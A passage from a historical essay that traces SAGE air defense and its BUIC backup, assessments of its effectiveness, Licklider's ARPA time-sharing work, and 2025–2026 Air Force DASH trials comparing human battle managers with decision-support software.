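A larger change came from the need to keep fighting if missiles destroyed the direction centers. The Air Force first responded by bringing back the manual system. Under Backup Interceptor Control (BUIC), selected radar stations again prepared to track aircraft and direct fighters by hand. This first phase, BUIC I, reached initial operation by December 1962, less than a year after the last SAGE center opened in Sioux City.

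The second phase, BUIC II, gave the stations small transistor computers made by Burroughs. Each station had to follow at least 40 aircraft and control at least ten interceptions at once, using data from up to five radars. Forty aircraft on a station's six screens is about seven per screen, while 400 on McGuire's 106 screens is about four. This rough comparison suggests that a BUIC crew would have had fewer people per aircraft to help the program with difficult tracks. But the planners put the stations at least 15 miles from expected targets, so the crew had a better chance of surviving an attack.

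The Defense Department cut the number of BUIC II stations from 34 to 14 and planned to replace them with 19 of an improved design, BUIC III. General John Gerhart, another NORAD commander, objected in October 1963 that the ten stations due by mid-1965 could control only about 100 interceptions, fewer than a tenth of the weapons available. He also pointed out that closing more direction centers would remove SAGE's ability to back itself up, because a center normally extended its coverage when a neighboring one failed.

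Burroughs delivered the first set to North Truro, on Cape Cod, in September 1964, eight months late. Lincoln Laboratory had planned to connect the radar there to Whirlwind eleven years earlier. By 1964, NORAD and Air Defense Command wanted to replace SAGE with an expanded form of the backup computer. The Defense Department kept the mixture of SAGE and BUIC, which it judged about as effective and considerably cheaper. Air Defense Command had also asked for an aircraft that could do a backup station's job, but the Air Force postponed it until after 1970. Its scientific advisers doubted that an airborne radar could yet distinguish aircraft from ground echoes, a larger version of the clutter problem that SAGE's mappers had worked on.

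### Whether SAGE worked

Edwards, in his 1998 talk with Earnest and Wong, said SAGE "probably would not have worked". He argued that it was easy to jam, that many of its tests had been fudged, and that missiles had made it almost obsolete by the time it was finished. He added that the Air Force had not expected to need it, because its strategy was to destroy Soviet bombers before they took off. He thought SAGE succeeded in other ways, by helping to create a computer industry and by persuading the public and the military that technology could solve the problem of nuclear war.

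NORAD's records support Edwards on jamming, and McMullen's account supports him on missiles. The charge about fudged tests is weaker, because Edwards gave no example in the talk and the military did report Deep River's bad results, at least in secret.

Edwards set a very high standard for success. He noted that defenders in the Battle of Britain shot down about 10 percent of attacking aircraft, and that even half a dozen nuclear-armed bombers getting through would be a catastrophe. If 200 bombers attacked, defenders would have to shoot down 97 percent to stop all but six. At Sky Shield's rate of a quarter or less, at least 150 would have reached their targets. By this standard the manual system would also have failed, as would probably any other air defense of the period.

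SAGE's own engineers did not agree on a reply. Earnest was harsher than Edwards, calling SAGE "a gigantic boondoggle" and saying that nobody had ever specified what kind of bomber attack it had to defeat. In his first week at Lincoln Laboratory, he asked a radar specialist what SAGE would do about jamming, and was told, "Well, we shut down." Earnest maintained that SAGE could not track bombers that were jamming and dropping chaff. In Deep River, moderate jamming and chaff impaired surveillance only slightly, which partly contradicts him, but he was much closer to the truth about barrage jamming.

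Earnest also complained that the Air Force had put many direction centers on SAC bases because their officers' clubs were better. An attack on the bombers would then have destroyed the air defense as well. His account of the motive is one man's recollection, told as a joke, but the vulnerability was real and led the Air Force to spend years planning BUIC.

Wong defended SAGE as an engineering achievement. He had heard that it was 98 percent reliable, which he called unheard of at the time. Edwards put a computer's downtime at one to ten hours a year. The two figures must measure different things, since 98 percent availability would allow about 175 hours of downtime a year. Both concern whether the equipment kept running, which it could do even when chaff filled a center's screens.

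McMullen credited SAGE with a major increase in the efficiency of radar surveillance, a more modest and better supported claim than victory in a nuclear war. In Deep River, SAGE tracked 30 to 40 unjammed aircraft almost perfectly, while RAND had found in 1951 that the manual system was unreliable against a mass raid. None of the trials described here compared the two directly by having manual and SAGE crews face the same attack under the same jamming. The defense also burdened attackers, even when some of their bombers got through. NORAD expected each heavy Soviet bomber to carry 3,500 pounds of chaff and jamming equipment in place of fuel or bombs.

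## From Licklider's ARPA office to air-battle software, 1962 to 2026

In March 1960, the Air Force canceled SAGE's underground centers and no longer had a use for the new IBM computers meant for them. The Defense Department still wanted computers for its commanders, and in June 1961, under pressure from the Kennedy administration, it gave the problem to its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). ARPA asked the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit adviser to the Pentagon, to study how computers could help with command and control, which means finding out what is happening in a conflict and directing forces in response. The institute finished its report, *Computers in Command and Control*, that November.

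The study group considered automated command and control the ultimate goal, but it thought that people commonly overrated what computers could do, and concluded that a command's staff "must still be the dominant information processing elements". SAGE had already gone further, since its computer processed most of the information about ordinary flights and left the crew the doubtful cases and the choice of weapons. The group's caution was still reasonable for commands in general because, unlike radar returns, most of the information that reaches a headquarters does not arrive in one standard form.

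The group recommended research on programming, languages for communication between people and computers, more reliable equipment, and how people perceive patterns and make decisions. It did not mention time-sharing, which soon became ARPA's main interest in the field.

### Interactive computing on a SAGE machine

Licklider became the first director of ARPA's new computing office in October 1962. He had told the officials recruiting him that command and control was essentially a problem of interaction between people and computers, and that nobody could direct a battle while writing a program for it. He had made the same complaint in his 1960 paper. He recalled to Aspray and Norberg that the budget was about $14 million, with $7 or $9 million already committed to a command and control contract with the System Development Corporation.

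Licklider did not think anyone had ever told him to run command and control research. Whenever he could, he got officials to describe his mission as interactive computing instead. He felt little pressure to make a military case because he believed that soldiers, businesses and scientists had the same general needs, though the details differed. Intelligence officers, for example, wanted a speech recognizer that could pick out a few critical words, while scientists wanted one that could follow continuous speech.

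The System Development Corporation had a leftover AN/FSQ-32, the transistor computer designed for SAGE's planned expansion. The corporation ran jobs on it in batches, one after another, with no user at the controls, and Licklider hated this. He paid a small firm run by Fredkin, his former colleague at BBN, to take Cambridge's ideas to California. He also backed a programmer there, Jules Schwartz, who turned the machine into a time-sharing system. By June 1963 many people could use it at once, each with a different program. It now did much of what Licklider had wanted from his "truly SAGE" system in 1957.

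The leftover computers also gave Licklider a reason to visit laboratories. As a government employee, he was not supposed to write other people's proposals, but he could ask researchers whether they wanted a SAGE computer and what they would do with it. Nobody wanted one, but the conversations led to proposals. Eight of the first nine organizations he funded in 1963 worked on time-sharing.

Choosing time-sharing meant accepting poorer displays. Screens worked only near the AN/FSQ-32, so distant users mostly had Teletypes, which printed text. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, had proposed a workstation with its own computer. Licklider funded him but asked him to use the AN/FSQ-32, 400 miles away in Santa Monica. Engelbart later called the first year very unproductive.

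The usual argument for sharing a computer was its cost, but in a 1962 paper with Welden Clark, a colleague at BBN, Licklider acknowledged that cost had restricted critical military systems such as SAGE less, where the need for interaction was greater or more evident. The cost argument was therefore weakest for the military, which was paying for the work. Licklider's preference for shared computers makes more sense as a step toward his network of thinking centers, which needed many people to share programs and stored information.

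### Artificial intelligence and command

Four of the nine organizations also received money for artificial intelligence. Licklider defended such research in "Artificial Intelligence, Military Intelligence, and Command and Control", a paper published in 1964 in a volume from a congress held in November 1962. He argued that artificial intelligence researchers happened to be working on problems also basic to command and control, and that their tools seemed likely to help process military information, but he did not promise a program that could run a battle.

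Licklider's argument was a cautious one to make to a sponsor interested in automation. It justified basic research with no delivery date, and a failure to automate command would not have refuted it. It also fit his 1960 view that people and computers would need to work together for years before machines did much military thinking alone.

Ivan Sutherland, who succeeded Licklider in 1964, was less attached to the partnership between people and computers. He argued that if a machine could prove new theorems by itself, a computer laboratory for helping mathematicians prove them would be useless. He predicted that in the distant future interest would move from people working with computers to computers that sensed and acted on the world directly. SAGE's computer already did some of this sensing, since it received data directly from radars.

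Licklider got a console in his Pentagon office only in his last few days there. According to his interview with Aspray and Norberg, Sutherland had to move it to a room big enough for only one person, because a senior officer, such as an admiral, was afraid to move his fingers while junior officers watched, in case he revealed that he didn't know what to do.

### Jordan's objection

In 1963 the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan challenged the way specialists had divided work since the Fitts list. In "Allocation of Functions Between Man and Machines in Automated Systems", he argued that designers should not compare people and machines item by item, because the two are complementary. To compare them on a task, a designer has to describe the human's work in the same engineering terms as the machine's. But once someone can describe a task that precisely, an engineer can usually build a machine that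 does it better. The comparison therefore tends to favor the machine and leaves out whatever the designer could not describe. Jordan thought a good system needed both, because people were flexible but inconsistent and machines were consistent but inflexible.

SAGE's height finding supports him. The computer and the operator shared the work of aiming the antenna, which a question about whether people or computers measured height better would have missed. The Sky Shield exercises also support him. When chaff disrupted automatic tracking, operators could track aircraft by hand, but they could not replace the automatic system.

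Other parts of SAGE weaken Jordan's objection. A computer could plot positions and calculate headings faster and more accurately than people could, so comparing the two correctly showed which should do those jobs. The Illinois experiments with Cornfield also showed that a fixed rule could handle part of a decision about reserves, which SAGE left to an officer's judgment. Calling people and machines complementary does not tell a designer where to divide a task, and SAGE's engineers often found out by trying a program and seeing where it failed. Jordan was right that a list was not enough to design the system, but comparisons were still useful.

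### The DASH experiments

The U.S. Air Force is now making such comparisons for jobs similar to the weapons director's. In its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of trials in Las Vegas, software developers work with air battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft during a battle. Companies and a military team write small programs, each for one kind of decision, and test them in simulated combat.

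*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an article from an Air Force public affairs office, describes the April 2025 trial. Battle managers worked through a scenario with their existing tools, then a similar but not identical one with the new software. *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Department of War, 2025) reports a comparable test that summer. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives separate scores for people and software in the September trial. The table shows the results.

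| Trial in 2025 | What the software proposed | Speed and output | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April | Possible, permitted and desirable actions against a target or other object | Average decision time with software fell sevenfold; three times as many valid solutions | About the same as people's |
| DASH 2, summer | The best available weapon for a target | Recommendations in under 10 seconds; 30 times as many options | About the same as people's |
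| DASH 3, September | Complete courses of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people | 97 percent of the best software's options valid, against 48 percent of people's |

In DASH 1 the crews used the software only after practicing without it. RAND's crews in the 1950s learned to handle several times their initial load without a computer, although they had weeks to do so. Practice is unlikely to explain all of a sevenfold gain in a two-week event, but it could explain some. Having half the crews start with the software would have separated its effect from that of practice.

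In DASH 2, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. That many options are of limited use, because an officer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to read those for one problem. Only 70 percent of one tool's recommendations were valid, though a single adjustment would have raised that to more than 90 percent. At 70 percent, 90 of every 300 options would be invalid. The officer needs software that can put a few good options at the top.

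DASH 3 has the most striking result, and also the most serious problems of comparison. The 97 percent is the score of the best software, while the 48 percent describes people's performance in general. Henley does not report an average for all the tools or a score for the best crew. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, gave further cautions in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026):

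- The organizers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.
- Everyone received about 20 pages to read beforehand, including tables of weapons data. People forgot or misremembered some of it, and the best software did not.
- The company with the highest score had adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form that its software could use.

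The company's preparation resembles the work of SAGE's manual data technicians, who put flight plans onto cards for the computer. Unless another program took over this work, somebody would have to repeat it whenever the data changed. The comparison of 19 minutes with one minute leaves it out. Still, forgetting data under pressure is a weakness in battle, and a tool that makes up for it would be valuable even if the gain were much smaller than these figures suggest. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action was one of 13 steps in producing a plan that forces could carry out.

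A larger trial in May 2026, called MASH, connected the three kinds of software so that one program's output became the next one's input. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes one captain's estimate that a team that had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task could, after a week of practice, complete five or six. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said the data analysis was still under way. In another DASH in July, a Space Force officer led the crew, and the rules of engagement changed during the scenario. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports no speeds or error rates for it.

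### Who decides

The officers running the trials say that people make the final decisions. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* reports Ohlund's distinction between the two arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person helps work out the options. With a human on the loop, the computer makes and ranks all the recommendations, and the person makes only some final decisions. Ohlund's team has mapped more than 50 decision points in command and control to work out which should go to people and which to machines.

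A person on the loop has a job much like the monitoring that Fitts and his colleagues warned against. The officer must notice a bad plan among many good ones without having made any of them. People whose own plans were valid less than half the time might miss such a plan, although finding a fault in a plan can be easier than writing a plan. The published DASH results do not include the share of invalid options that officers caught, the figure that would best show whether their final decision was a safeguard.

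The DASH 3 scores also have the weakness that Jordan described, because they compare people with software on the same task and don't measure how the two perform together. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, told Henley that some of the software's proposals were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation. The pair could do better than either alone if officers regularly improved such proposals, or worse than the software if they sometimes replaced valid plans with worse ones.

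### Compared with a SAGE weapons director

| Part of the job | SAGE weapons director | Air battle manager using the trial software |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what may be done | Received the target from the senior director, after identification | Considers actions that the software lists as possible, permitted and desirable |
| Choosing a weapon | Chose a squadron from a display of places and times for interception | Chooses from weapons that the software has ranked |
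| Planning the attack | Chose the tactics, and the computer calculated the headings | Reviews complete plans that can include refueling, jamming and cyber support |
| Giving the order | Ordered fighters to take off | Cannot order space or cyber attacks, but prepares those options for a commander |
| Getting the program changed | Waited for a new version, often for months | Spoke to developers in the room, who made changes during the trial |

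The task of choosing a weapon has changed least, although the trial software lists the options and also recommends one. In making a recommendation, the software is closer to ICON I, the Illinois program, than to SAGE.

The DASH 3 problems required much broader planning than a SAGE weapons director's job, which was mostly to get fighters to an aircraft. They included protecting a drifting Navy ship and moving aircraft from a damaged base. For attacks outside the air battle manager's authority, Ohlund compared the job to that of a staff officer preparing choices for a general. In that role, the manager has less power to act than a SAGE weapons director had over fighters, despite having far more capable software.

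The division of work in DASH only partly matches the one Licklider proposed in 1960. The commander still sets the goal and a person still judges the result, but the software produces the candidate plans. Licklider expected people to form the hypotheses and the computer to test them. An officer who only chooses among the software's plans gives up part of the work Licklider reserved for people, but would come closer to the partnership he had in mind by using them to think of a better plan.
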